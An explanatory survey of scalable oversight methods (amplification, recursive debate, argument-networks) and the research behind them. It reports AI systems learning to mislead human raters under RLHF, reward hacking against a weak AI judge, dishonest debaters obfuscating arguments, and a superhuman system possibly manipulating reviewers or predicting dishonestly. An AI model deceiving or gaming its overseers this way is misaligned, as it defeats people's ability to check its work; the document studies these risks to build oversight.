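# Recursive debate, amplification and argument-networks as ways for humans to oversee AI

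## Why check an AI's argument in small steps

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably check unaided. A typical example is a long piece of expert work, such as the big report on public policy or scientific experiments that Julian Michael describes in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is right, and so cannot give the AI system useful feedback on it. In one family of proposals, the AI system presents its argument as many small connected steps. People judge single steps, or another model predicts how they would judge them, and an agreed rule combines those judgments into a verdict on the whole argument.

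### How approval becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models, begins with people rating a sample of the model's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to imitate those ratings. The developer then adjusts the language model, over many rounds, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater short of time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training directly optimizes the score, so it makes answers more correct only to the extent that correct answers score higher.

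On easy work, the answers people approve are usually correct, even when nobody can write down exact criteria for them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether an image contains a bus. The paper warns about work that lacks clear criteria and on which human judgment is also systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a new AI system. On such work, approval no longer indicates correctness, and training makes matters worse even if the AI system has no hidden aim. Reviewers catch some kinds of mistake and miss others, so training on their feedback discourages the kinds they catch and leaves mostly the kinds they miss.

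In a 2018 talk, Amanda Askell imagined an AI system running a large set of industrial robots. No person could review the whole operation and judge whether it was going well, so human feedback would become less accurate as the AI system became more capable.

It is harder to establish how much of this happens in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues gave human evaluators three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. On the story questions, with a reward model built for the task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. A critique of the experiment, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traced much of this to faults in the code. The training program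 had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer had enough information to answer the question, and the reward model was not given the story at all. The critics fixed these faults, switched to a newer model and re-ran one setting without the human evaluators. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behaviour did not appear.

So the original numbers are poor evidence about normal RLHF. But the critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and the faults they found illustrate why. A reward model that never sees the story, much like a person who cannot check the work, can only reward an argument for sounding plausible. In a cleaner example from Google DeepMind, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the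 judge. With no opponent to point out errors, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

AI systems now write whole research papers, and readers are not good at finding the errors in them. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that carries out computational research, and reports a test in which reviewers had an hour to find errors planted in a paper the system had written. Four reviewers had the paper and its code. One of them found a single planted error, and the other three found none. Another four could also question an AI assistant with access to the full research record, and they found 3.5 each on average. The groups were too small for the exact figures to be reliable, but many people would have trusted a check by an expert reader who had the code.

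Part of the difficulty is that some errors look plausible. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines numbers in AI-written papers that the AI agents' own files do not support. In a hand-labelled sample, roughly four in five of these numbers did exist in the files, but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A search of the files will find such a number, so to notice the error, a reader has to check that the number belongs to the result the sentence describes.

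### Cutting a case into pieces

The hope behind these methods is that a case too large for one person to judge can be cut into pieces that a person can judge. Askell's version puts the big question at the top of a tree and breaks it down until the bottom level holds things people can check. For example, a person can say whether one small action by one robot will have one small outcome, even if nobody can say whether the whole set of robots is well organised.

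Some evidence suggests that the way a record is organised affects how well it can be checked, at least when the checker is an AI model. In a test reported in *DiscoveryAgent*, an AI auditor had to pick out the false claims among 50 drawn from a research run, half of which had been falsified. With a record organised step by step, the auditor scored 0.965 on a scale where 1 means that it caught every false claim and raised no false alarms. With the report alone, it scored 0.268. Another agent's records were complete but poorly organised, and its report had lost a warning about using the same data both to choose a model and to grade it. The evidence for this problem was still in the records, but it was scattered over separate experiments, and all three auditors missed it.

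Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. An AI system has finished a social science research project whose results depend on a statistical modelling assumption. According to its report, the assumption is justified because most of 99 published studies support it. Nobody has time to check all 99 studies.

The claim about the assumption is the root, or top question, of a *decomposition tree*. Its subquestions sit below it, and the *leaves* at the bottom are questions a person can answer directly. This root has 99 subquestions, one for each study: is the study correct, and does it support the assumption? Whether a study is correct depends on its sample, measurements and statistics, so most of these subquestions have to be split again, perhaps several times, to reach leaves. If each study raised only ten questions that a person could answer directly,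 the tree would have 990 leaves.

The *aggregation rule* turns the answers to subquestions into an answer to the question above them. Li and colleagues ask that everyone agree on the rule before the argument begins, and that it give the right answer whenever the subquestions are answered correctly. In the example, the rule is a majority vote, so the assumption counts as justified if at least 50 of the 99 studies pass. The rule for a mathematical proof would be stricter, since every step has to hold.

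How much checking a case needs depends on the rule and on how close the count is. Suppose the AI system claims that 66 of the 99 studies support the assumption. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 studies actually support it, so at least 17 of the 66 entries are false, about one in four. A person who picks ten of the 66 at random and checks them properly has about a 96% chance of finding a false one. Finding one would show that the count can't be trusted, though it wouldn't prove the assumption unjustified. Now suppose the AI system claims exactly 50 studies. A single false entry would overturn the majority, and ten random checks would find it only one time in five, so the person would have to check all 50 to be sure.

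### Judges, debaters and what a good procedure should guarantee

The *judge* is the person or, in many experiments, the weaker AI model that decides whether a claim, a step or a side in a debate is right. A *debater* is an AI system rewarded for getting the judge to accept its side.

Three designs combine these parts differently. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes iterated amplification as breaking a hard evaluation into simpler subproblems that people can supervise and recombine. In recursive debate, two AI systems argue against each other and keep narrowing the dispute. Holland, Zhu and Xue write in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that this continues until the systems reach disagreements that a judge with limited resources can resolve. Tor Økland Barstad's argument-networks, described in *alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*,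 lay out an entire argument as linked steps. A program then scores the whole argument from predictions of how human reviewers would judge each step by itself.

To find out whether an opponent helps the judge, experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In the standard version, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use consultancy as a stand-in for the signal that RLHF provides, and their human judges were no more accurate after a consultancy than before it. Consultancy also resembles everyday use of AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that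 someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in a consultancy. It also notes that when people played the consultant, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

An opponent can point out evidence that the other debater leaves out. But debate does not reward truth directly. Michael and colleagues, for example, told their AI debaters that winning means persuading the judge. The rules therefore have to be designed so that truth wins, and theorists look for two guarantees. *Completeness* means that an honest AI system can always defend a true claim successfully, whatever its opponent tries. *Soundness* means that the procedure catches a false claim with a known probability, whatever its defender tries.

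Improving one can worsen the other. In the example of the 99 studies, a procedure could reject every narrow majority because one error would overturn it. That would improve soundness considerably, but it would also reject an honest report on an assumption supported by exactly 50 studies.

### Three questions for the evidence

Much research judgment cannot be split into steps as neatly as a count of studies can. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how relevant an experiment on one model is to the behaviour of another, a subquestion that might come up in assessing a new AI system. Experts may disagree even about a question this small. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is still useful as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the original question, but they consider it an open question how far this holds for AI safety research.

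The rule that combines the pieces of an argument may not reward truth. A majority vote across 99 studies counts each one as independent evidence. If 40 of them draw on the same faulty survey, all 40 go wrong together, and a person who checks one study at a time may never notice the shared source. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case with ten research papers, each offering evidence that a new AI system is not pursuing a hidden goal. The ten papers make a strong case if they are independent, but a far weaker one if they all assume the same wrong theory of how such systems behave, even if no paper misreports anything. They say existing oversight methods have no good way to combine evidence that is correlated like this.

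Human judgments of single steps may not hold up when an AI is optimised against them. A person who judges ordinary steps in an argument well may still misjudge steps that an AI learned to produce because similar judges approved of them. Researchers use the term *judge hacking* for cases where an AI in training learns to win the judge's approval without being right. The mathematical work mostly sets this problem aside. Li and colleagues, for instance, define the correct answer at a leaf as whatever the human judge answers there, so their guarantees do not cover a judge who is wrong.

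Real judges make systematic errors. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) sorts debate judges' written explanations by the kind of reasoning they used. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, although this also depended on how hard the case was. No kind of reasoning protected judges from the biases under study. This is awkward for a method built on small steps, because a bias that misleads a judge on one step can mislead them on every similar step, and checking more of those steps will not reveal it.

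## How amplification and recursive debate divide a question

Iterated amplification and recursive debate both train AI systems using trees of questions like the one for the 99 studies. In amplification a person splits the question, while in debate an AI system does.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) illustrates amplification with the choice between two designs for a public transit system. People may judge such designs poorly, and a model that imitates their judgments may do so too. Training a model on how transit systems turn out would take about ten years per data point. A person could judge better by asking one AI assistant which design is more useful, another what each would cost and another what might go wrong, and then weighing the answers. The assistants can all be copies of one model.

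*Amplification* is this combination of a person and several copies of the current model. Christiano and colleagues turn it into a training loop with four processes that run side by side:

1. A person takes a question, puts a subquestion to the model and reads the answer. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person answers the original question.
2. A second model, the human predictor, learns from the records of these sessions to imitate the person, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the answers.
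3. The predictor takes the person's place on a much larger number of questions, while copies of the main model go on answering the subquestions.
4. The main model trains on the results. It receives only each question and its final answer, and learns to give that answer directly.

At first the main model answers at random, so the person does well only on questions they could have answered alone. In the example of the 99 studies, these are the leaves, such as whether one study's sample was large enough. Once the model has learned to answer the leaves, the person can judge a whole study by asking it ten of them, and the model then learns to judge a study directly. The person can then ask about all 99 studies and count the answers, and the model learns to answer the root question, with the person splitting a question only once at every stage.

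The finished model doesn't build a tree. Christiano and colleagues see this as an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole, and the model is free to find a better way. But someone who doubts the final answer has no steps to inspect. A variant in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) partly addresses this by having a person with access to the model examine the model itself as training changes it.

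The loop works only if a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, their answers are still worth learning from. The method has no independent source of correct answers. For example, whether a transit system is good depends on how the person weighs cost against convenience, and the model learns that weighting, including any mistakes in it.

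### HCH, the ideal version

If this training worked perfectly and never stopped, the model would imitate a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Researchers call this ideal HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". For the 99 studies, one copy would take the root question, 99 copies would take a study each and 990 copies would answer the leaves. Nobody can copy a person this way, but HCH defines the target for amplification as the answer the person would reach with that much help.

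It is less clear that this answer would be good. All the copies have the same blind spots, so if the person has never heard of a certain flaw in survey design, none of the 1,090 will look for it. Abram Demski is uncertain whether HCH should be the standard at all, and in his essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* he looks for a way to justify debate without it.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small computing puzzles. In one, the model received a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and had to say where an item ends up after many applications of the rule. To find where an item lands after 40 applications, one can ask where it lands after 20, and then where the resulting item lands after another 20. The other puzzles included finding the shortest route through a network and working out the value of a variable from a chain of definitions.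 A short program, rather than a person, split the questions.

The model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a comparison model trained on the correct answers, although it used about twice as much computation per question. Amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers. This is encouraging because a person's time is expensive and learning to split a question can be much easier than learning to solve it.

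Mistakes in subanswers carried up to the answers that depended on them, so accuracy fell slightly with each additional level of splitting. The puzzles stayed manageable because the splitting program never made a bad split and got correct answers to the simplest questions straight from the data. The training questions also already covered every subquestion the program would ask. A developer working on transit systems would have to arrange this coverage.

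The experiments showed that the loop can learn stably without an answer key. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments gave no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real problems. Other work has since used the name. In *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), Deep Cogito announced open language models trained with "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", which it describes as a form of iterative self-improvement.

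### Recursive debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) begins with a simple game in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. For example, when the question is where to go on holiday, Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side gives up hope of changing the judge's mind.

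All the possible arguments and replies about a question form a huge tree, and a single debate follows one path through it. If both debaters are strong, the path is evidence about the whole tree, because each has a reason to steer towards the other's weakest point. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play one game of Go. The winner is probably the better player, even if the amateur can't evaluate the moves.

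The debate is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. This gives Bob a reason to expose Alice's false statements. If the developer instead rewarded both debaters for seeming honest, they could both earn the reward by agreeing on the same lie. Neither debater has to lie, however, and both may give the same answer.

Debate depends on an assumption that Irving and colleagues state openly, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, they hope that the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. In an idealised model, they prove that debate could then settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class, with a judge who can only do quick calculations. But they say that whether the assumption holds in a particular setting is an empirical question, and their only experiment was a small game with images of digits. One reason to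 doubt the assumption, which a commenter on Demski's essay pointed out, is that explaining what is wrong with a misleading argument often takes longer than making the argument. Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Two debaters might learn to be honest, then forget how to refute lies because there are none left to refute, and then one of them could win by lying again.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes problems with the free-form game in 2019 experiments at OpenAI, where human debaters argued over tricky physics questions in front of a non-expert judge. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or change the subject, and the judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer. The researchers therefore changed the rules so that each round narrows the debate. A debater supports a claim with two to four smaller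 claims, and the opponent objects to some of them. The debater can concede or challenge each objection. The next round is about a single challenged objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. As a precaution, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue.

In the simplest form of recursive debate, Alice supports a claim with sub-claims, and Bob picks one to dispute. Alice then supports that sub-claim with smaller ones, and Bob picks again, until they reach one the judge can check directly.

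### What a person has to read

Suppose Alice claims that at least 50 of the 99 studies support the modelling assumption, when only 49 do. If nobody pointed out the false entry, a person would have to check all 50 studies on Alice's list, which would take 500 questions.

Irving and colleagues' method for counting prime numbers also works here. Alice divides the numbered studies into two halves and makes a claim about each, for example that at least 26 of the first 50 and at least 24 of the other 49 support the assumption. The two numbers have to add up to at least 50, so at least one of the claims is false. Bob picks a false one, and Alice divides that group the same way. After at most seven choices, one study remains, which Alice says supports the assumption and Bob says doesn't. Alice then answers the ten questions about that study, and Bob picks a wrong answer for the judge to check.

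By the end, the judge has read at most 25 short statements (the original claim, up to 14 counts and ten answers about one study). The judge also has to settle one question by looking at the study itself. If Alice's claim were true, she could give true counts at every division, and Bob would have no false claim to pick.

The words "at least" matter because, if Alice had to give an exact count, Bob could win by finding a single miscounted study even when a large majority supported the assumption. Irving and colleagues suggest something similar for arguments built on several pieces of weak evidence. Each debater would state how confident they are in each piece and could lose a point only by overstating their confidence. They don't know how well this would work. The halving method is exact when the pieces combine by simple addition, but much evidence doesn't combine that way.

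Amplification divides the reading differently. A person who takes the root question reads 99 short answers and counts them. A person who takes the question about one study reads ten answers, and a person at a leaf looks at one detail of one study. Nobody has to do all of these for the same report, because people demonstrate each kind of step on a sample of training questions and the human predictor does the rest. A person working alone would have to work through every leaf, and Li and colleagues note that the number of leaves grows quickly with depth. If every question splits into *q* subquestions, a tree with *d* levels of splitting has *q*^*d* leaves, so ten subquestions per question and six levels would give a million leaves.

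Because the person reads so little, small errors in the assistants' answers can go unnoticed. Suppose the model judges each study correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent. The count will almost certainly show a majority if 66 studies support the assumption, but only about six times in ten if exactly 50 do. Debate has a clear advantage here, provided Bob knows which entry is false. In a slide presentation, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe the same division of labour, in which the debaters understand the full tree and the person verifies one path. *Debate is efficient with your time*, a later paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), found that in theory the part a judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

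The judge in a debate still has to take a great deal on trust. In the example, the judge looks at one study and accepts the claims about the others because Bob didn't dispute them. In their instructions, Barnes and colleagues told judges that exactly one debater was trying to be truthful, and that when the objections had run out, the remaining claims probably had no obvious flaw. Demski worries about the early stages of training, when neither debater is good yet. Bob may then leave a false claim undisputed because he missed the error, and a judge who trusts the claim will reward Alice for it.

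### Who has to find the decomposition

Both methods draw on the *factored cognition hypothesis*, the idea that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into pieces small enough for a person to handle. In a reply to Demski's essay, Rohin Shah distinguished two versions of this hypothesis.

On the strong version, a person faced with any question can either answer it correctly or come up with a way to split it into subquestions and combine their answers into the right one. On the weak version, a suitable tree of subquestions only has to exist for any question with a correct answer. A person must be able to check every leaf, and to check every step above the leaves assuming the answers below it are right. They must also never approve a wrong answer when the answers below it are correct.

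Following a mathematical proof can be much easier than finding it. To prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, we can multiply together all the primes in any finite list and add one. The result must have a prime factor that isn't on the list, so no finite list is complete. Many people can follow each of these steps, but far fewer would have thought to multiply the primes together and add one.

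Shah argued that HCH and amplification need the strong version, because a person does the splitting, while debate needs only the weak version. Debate does, however, need debaters good enough to find the tree. For example, if 40 of the 99 studies share one faulty survey, the person in amplification has to think of asking whether the studies share any data. In debate, Bob can point out the shared survey, as long as the rules let Bob challenge the step from the 99 verdicts to the conclusion as well as the verdicts themselves.

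Amplification doesn't have to differ from debate in this way, though. Irving and colleagues suggest changing how the part of an amplification system that asks subquestions is trained. Instead of learning to imitate a person, it would learn to expose errors in the answers. The person would then no longer have to think of the right questions.

Recursive debate also demands a lot of the debaters. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) formally states the requirement that some AI strategy can correctly answer every question in the tree. Without that ability, a debater might offer an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with feasible effort.

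Shah used the weak version to argue that an honest debater who speaks first will always win. The honest debater states the answer and the subanswers that support it. The opponent has to dispute one of the subanswers, which moves the debate one step closer to a leaf. The debate eventually reaches a leaf, where the judge confirms the honest answer.

Demski replied that the opponent might not cooperate. Suppose the honest debater proves that 2 + 2 = 4 from three simpler sums. The opponent could ignore all three and argue that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and the answer must be one less. If the debate then turns to the opponent's sums, the opponent can support each one with another false sum, and the debate never reaches anything the judge can check. Shah's remedy was to make the debaters explore both arguments, which doubles the work. This seems to deal with the evasion, and it resembles the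 rules that Barnes and colleagues used. It doesn't help when a true argument is too long for the debate. A debate of limited length needs a shallow tree, and Shah accepted that some questions presumably have no tree shallow enough.

Taken literally, even the weak version is false. Demski's counterexample was the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before meeting Socrates. There is a correct answer, perhaps fish, but no argument can establish it because no evidence survives. Shah agreed, and explained that we should expect a debate to give only an answer that people could justify, which here would be that nobody can know. This is a reasonable standard for an AI system, but it doesn't tell us how many useful questions have a tree that people can check. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that some tasks don't split cleanly and that subtasks can lose the context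 they need. It treats which tasks can usefully be split as an open question.

### Debate without factored cognition

Demski wanted an argument for debate that would hold even if factored cognition failed. It assumes instead that if an argument is bad, someone can explain to a person why. Demski calls such an explanation a *defeater*. A defeater can also be misleading, in which case it should have its own defeater.

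In Demski's version of the game, the judge scores each statement as it comes. Suppose someone has found $100 and asks what to do with it. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets. If the objection convinces the judge, the objector gains one point and the first system loses two. The loss is larger than the gain so that a debater who has been caught out will concede instead of risking another misleading reply. Demski argued that under zero-sum scoring, a losing debater has nothing to lose by continuing and might win just by having the last word.

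Shah pointed out that the penalty could also protect a liar. If the first debater lies, the second may keep quiet, because exposing the lie risks a misleading reply and a loss of two points. Demski eventually conceded that the new scoring helped only under rather strange assumptions. Shah withdrew the claim that Demski's assumption about defeaters implies the weak version of factored cognition.

The more serious problem is that honest arguments may have convincing rebuttals too. Shah argued that if every statement, true or false, has a reply that persuades the judge, then no scoring rule based on the judge's opinion can make honesty the only good strategy. Demski thought that persuasive replies to true statements probably exist, but hoped that AI systems would find them harder to learn during training than honest replies to false statements. By the end of the exchange, Demski was less confident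 in debate, partly because this hope depends on assumptions about training that would be hard to verify.

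## Argument-networks and predicted human reviews

In Tor Økland Barstad's argument-networks, an AI system writes out every step of an argument in advance, and software predicts how people would review each step. A debate produces only the parts of an argument that the opponent disputes.

Barstad intended the proposal for future AI systems with superhuman abilities, which may produce arguments regardless of whether they are true. No one has implemented it, and Barstad published only explanations and sample fragments.

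### What a node holds

A *node* holds either one assumption or one step of inference. If it holds an assumption, a reviewer says whether they agree with it. If it holds a step, the node lists the assumptions the step starts from, its conclusion and a short argument for why the conclusion follows. The reviewer then says whether the conclusion follows, without having to believe the assumptions.

The conclusion of one node can serve as an assumption in later nodes, which links them into a network. One conclusion may be used in several nodes, and several arguments may support the same conclusion, so most networks wouldn't be trees. Nodes are written in ordinary language, but more strictly than usual, with unclear terms explained and the referent of each pronoun marked. The network also records when two nodes use a term in the same sense, so that software can follow the connection.

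The proof that there is no largest prime number can show how this works. Barstad also took a sample node from this theorem, but the way the proof is divided below is only an illustration. Let *p* be any prime, and let *N* be one more than the product of all the primes up to *p*. If *p* is 5, for example, *N* is 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31.

1. Assumption: every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor.
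2. Step from the definition of *N*: *N* is greater than 1.
3. Step from the definition of *N*: no prime up to *p* is a factor of *N*, because dividing *N* by any of them leaves a remainder of 1.
4. Step from nodes 1, 2 and 3: *N* has a prime factor greater than *p*.
5. Step from node 4: since *p* could be any prime, there is always a larger one, so there is no largest prime.

A reviewer at node 4 would see something like this:

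- Assumption A: every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor.
- Assumption B: *N* is a whole number greater than 1.
- Assumption C: no prime up to *p* is a factor of *N*.
- Conclusion: *N* has a prime factor greater than *p*.
- Argument: by A and B, *N* has a prime factor. By C, this factor is not one of the primes up to *p*, so it is greater than *p*.
- Terms: *p* is a prime number. A prime factor of a number is a prime that divides it without a remainder.

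The reviewer can't tell from this how the AI system constructed *N*, or what the whole argument is supposed to prove. Barstad thinks it is probably better if reviewers don't know the topic. One likely benefit is that belief in the final conclusion can't lead them to accept a weak step. They also never have to keep the whole argument in mind. Even at a node that concludes with the answer to a famous open problem, the reviewer only has to say whether that answer follows from the assumptions listed there.

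A small step can still take a long time to review, because the reviewer may first have to learn the concepts it uses. Barstad expects some reviews to take 30 to 60 minutes or more, and wants reviewers to practise first on test nodes of the same type. People wouldn't need to review every inference, because once reviewers accept a general rule of inference, a program can apply it as often as needed.

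### Questions for the reviewers

Reviewers say whether they agree and how confident they are. For example, they might say that when they feel this sure, they expect to be wrong no more than 1% of the time. They can also rank several claims by confidence. This gives the program that scores the network more information, and it may make reviewers think harder.

Other questions are about how well the AI system wrote the node. Is any term open to more than one reading? Does the node break a rule the reviewer was given? Does it contain exactly one step? Node 4 might fail on the last question, because it shows first that *N* has a prime factor and then that this factor is greater than *p*. A strict rule would require two nodes.

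Even if every step is sound, the AI system may have put the network together badly. Suppose node 4 left out assumption B. The conclusion would no longer follow, because the node would no longer rule out *N* being 1, which has no prime factors. To catch this, Barstad would ask reviewers whether the node lists everything its argument relies on. Or suppose nodes 2 and 3 defined *N* differently. Each could pass review alone, but node 4 couldn't combine them because they would be about different numbers. A reviewer who saw both definitions side by side could spot the mismatch.

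A question about linking could also help with the 99 studies. The step from 99 separate verdicts to a conclusion about the modelling assumption relies on the studies not sharing a serious flaw. If the node doesn't list this, a reviewer may notice that it is missing. The AI system would then have to add it as an assumption for someone to judge, since the question about linking can't show whether it is true.

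Barstad would also limit what a node can contain by giving the AI system a short list of *templates*. A template fixes almost all the wording of a step and leaves only a few blanks for the AI system to fill, so there is little room for persuasive wording. Barstad's example has the form of the argument that Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, and so Socrates is mortal. The first half of node 4 fits this form: *N* is a whole number greater than 1, all whole numbers greater than 1 have a prime factor, and so *N* has a prime factor.

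Barstad wants as few templates as possible, each restrictive but usable on many topics. A strict scoring program could give zero to any network with a node that fits none of them. This would work better in mathematics and computing than for questions such as how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to another. Templates control only the form of a step. "All the studies on this list are reliable" would fit the Socrates template, but reviewers would still have to judge whether it is true.

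### Why software predicts most of the reviews

People could review the nodes themselves, but Barstad expects them to review only a small fraction, or none, partly because of the time it would take. If a network had 10,000 nodes and each took half an hour to review, one reviewer would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. The AI system may also have to write many networks before it finds a good one.

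The other main reason is safety, because a superhuman AI system might be able to manipulate the people who read its arguments, and nobody knows how easy that would be. Barstad would therefore hide the content of nodes from the system's operators by default. Some people would still have to review nodes, if only to test the predictions. They could start with arguments written by people, and work without internet access and with little contact with the operators.

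Splitting the argument makes the predictions easier to test. In an unfinished draft, *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, Barstad points out that a mathematician might need years to evaluate a whole proof, but could review one step in a single sitting, preferably in 3 to 30 minutes. An experimenter could then compare the real review with the prediction. Barstad also suggests predicting how people would answer under good conditions, such as when they are rested and have just been reminded of common errors. Software could also focus on the reviewers who are hardest to fool.

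### How this differs from debate

A debate follows one path through the possible arguments, while a network sets out the whole case. In a network about the 99 studies, even the claims Bob didn't dispute would get a predicted review. Barstad thinks debate may need less computation than a network.

In the original form of debate, the judge also has to follow the conversation to the end. Irving and colleagues wanted it to be short enough for the judge's opinion to settle by the last statement. An argument-network can be much longer, because each reviewer considers only one node and the context needed to understand it. Recursive debate differs less from a network, because its judge also ends up with one small question, but that judge knows what the debate is about and has read the claims that led to the question.

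Debate depends on competition between the debaters, but an argument-network needs only one AI system, which tries to get the highest score it can. A second system could be added to compete with it, for example by trying to extend the first one's network until it supports two contradictory conclusions.

This last difference is probably the most important. Bob can tell the judge that study 37 used the wrong sample, but the reviewer of a node about study 37 has only the AI system's own account and has to notice the problem without help. Barstad's main substitute for an opponent is to have AI systems argue both for and against a claim, and see whether both networks score highly.

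Amplification and debate don't need a person for every judgment either. Amplification trains a human predictor, and Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the judge to save human time. But in those methods people regularly read what the AI systems write, so there are always new human answers to check the predictor against. Barstad's safety rules would leave few such answers.

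In Barstad's tentative comparison, debate is simpler, so it may be easier to get working, and it may suit AI systems of roughly human ability. Argument-networks might give a stronger assurance that nobody is being tricked, if they work at all. Barstad warns that this comparison may reflect an incomplete understanding of debate.

### Competing predictors

The predictors don't have to be perfect and may decline to predict, but Barstad requires them not to be overconfident, and suggests training them in contests called *Bayes-games*. In these, two AI systems predict how people will answer a question and say how sure they are, then gain or lose points when the real answers come in. Each can also point out the other's predictions that look wrong or too confident, which helps the experimenters decide what to test.

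The scoring has to penalize overconfidence. Barstad gives no formula, but one standard choice is the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the actual answer. Suppose reviewers accept a certain kind of step 80% of the time. A predictor that assigns 80% to acceptance will average −0.50 points per step, while one that assigns 99% will average −0.93.

Predictions are harder to check for nodes that nobody is willing to show to people. An AI system might guess which nodes these are and predict badly, or dishonestly, on them. Barstad proposes rewarding programs for being short as well as accurate. For example, an AI system might have to write a program that computes the area of a square, which testers only try on sides between 3.2 and 4.77. To make the program give a false area for a side of 10, the system would have to add code for that case, and it would lose to a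 competitor whose program just multiplies the side by itself.

Barstad accepts that this won't always work, because a short program can fit the tested cases and fail elsewhere. It seems especially doubtful for human judgment, which nobody has described with a short formula. Barstad also suggests trusting a prediction only when several differently built systems agree. This is easier to apply, but it would still fail if all the systems made the same mistake.

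### How well models predict people

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They tested it on participants left out of the training data, using a logarithmic score like the one above. When the scores are converted into probabilities, Centaur assigned people's actual choices about 64% on average, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for the same language model without the extra training.

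Centaur's result on logical reasoning matters most for argument-networks, and it is less encouraging. Binz and colleagues kept logical reasoning out of the training data, then tested Centaur on questions based on the entrance exam for American law schools. Centaur predicted people's answers better than the original language model did, but its score corresponds to a probability of only about 19% for the answers people gave, and spreading the probability evenly over five possible answers would give 20%. Reviewing a step of inference is much closer to this task than to the learning and gambling games that made up a large part of the training data.

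When predicting each choice, Centaur also had access to the participant's earlier choices in the session, a kind of information that a predictor of reviews might lack. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur was much less convincing when it generated behaviour by itself. In one task the rewards switched partway through, and in some runs Centaur never changed its choices in response.

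Later work suggests that the range of the training data seriously limits such models. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. On familiar experiments, some with fewer than a billion parameters matched Centaur, which has 70 billion. On 18 experiments from outside the training data, only three of the fourteen beat the best ordinary language model in the comparison. Oh and Gobet call such models' estimates "unvalidated" beyond the kinds of experiment in the training data.

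They did find evidence against the criticism that these models ignore the questions and just continue the pattern of earlier choices. When they hid the content of the questions and feedback, the models lost about three quarters of their gains from training.

The AI system that writes the best arguments may not be the best at predicting reviewers. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) draws on an even larger collection, with data from 208,021 participants. It reports that post-training, the later stages of training that turn a raw language model into a useful assistant, makes the model behave less like people.

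### Predicting one particular person

Barstad wants to know how many reviewers would object and which ones. The closest evidence comes from *digital twins*, language models that receive a lot of information about one person and answer new questions as that person would. People don't always repeat their own answers, so researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by how consistently the person answers when asked again. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins based on interviews and surveys scored 0.86 by this measure on a general social survey, but 0.66 on economic games. Twins based on a survey of more than 500 questions scored 0.88 with a raw accuracy of about 72%, so people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time.

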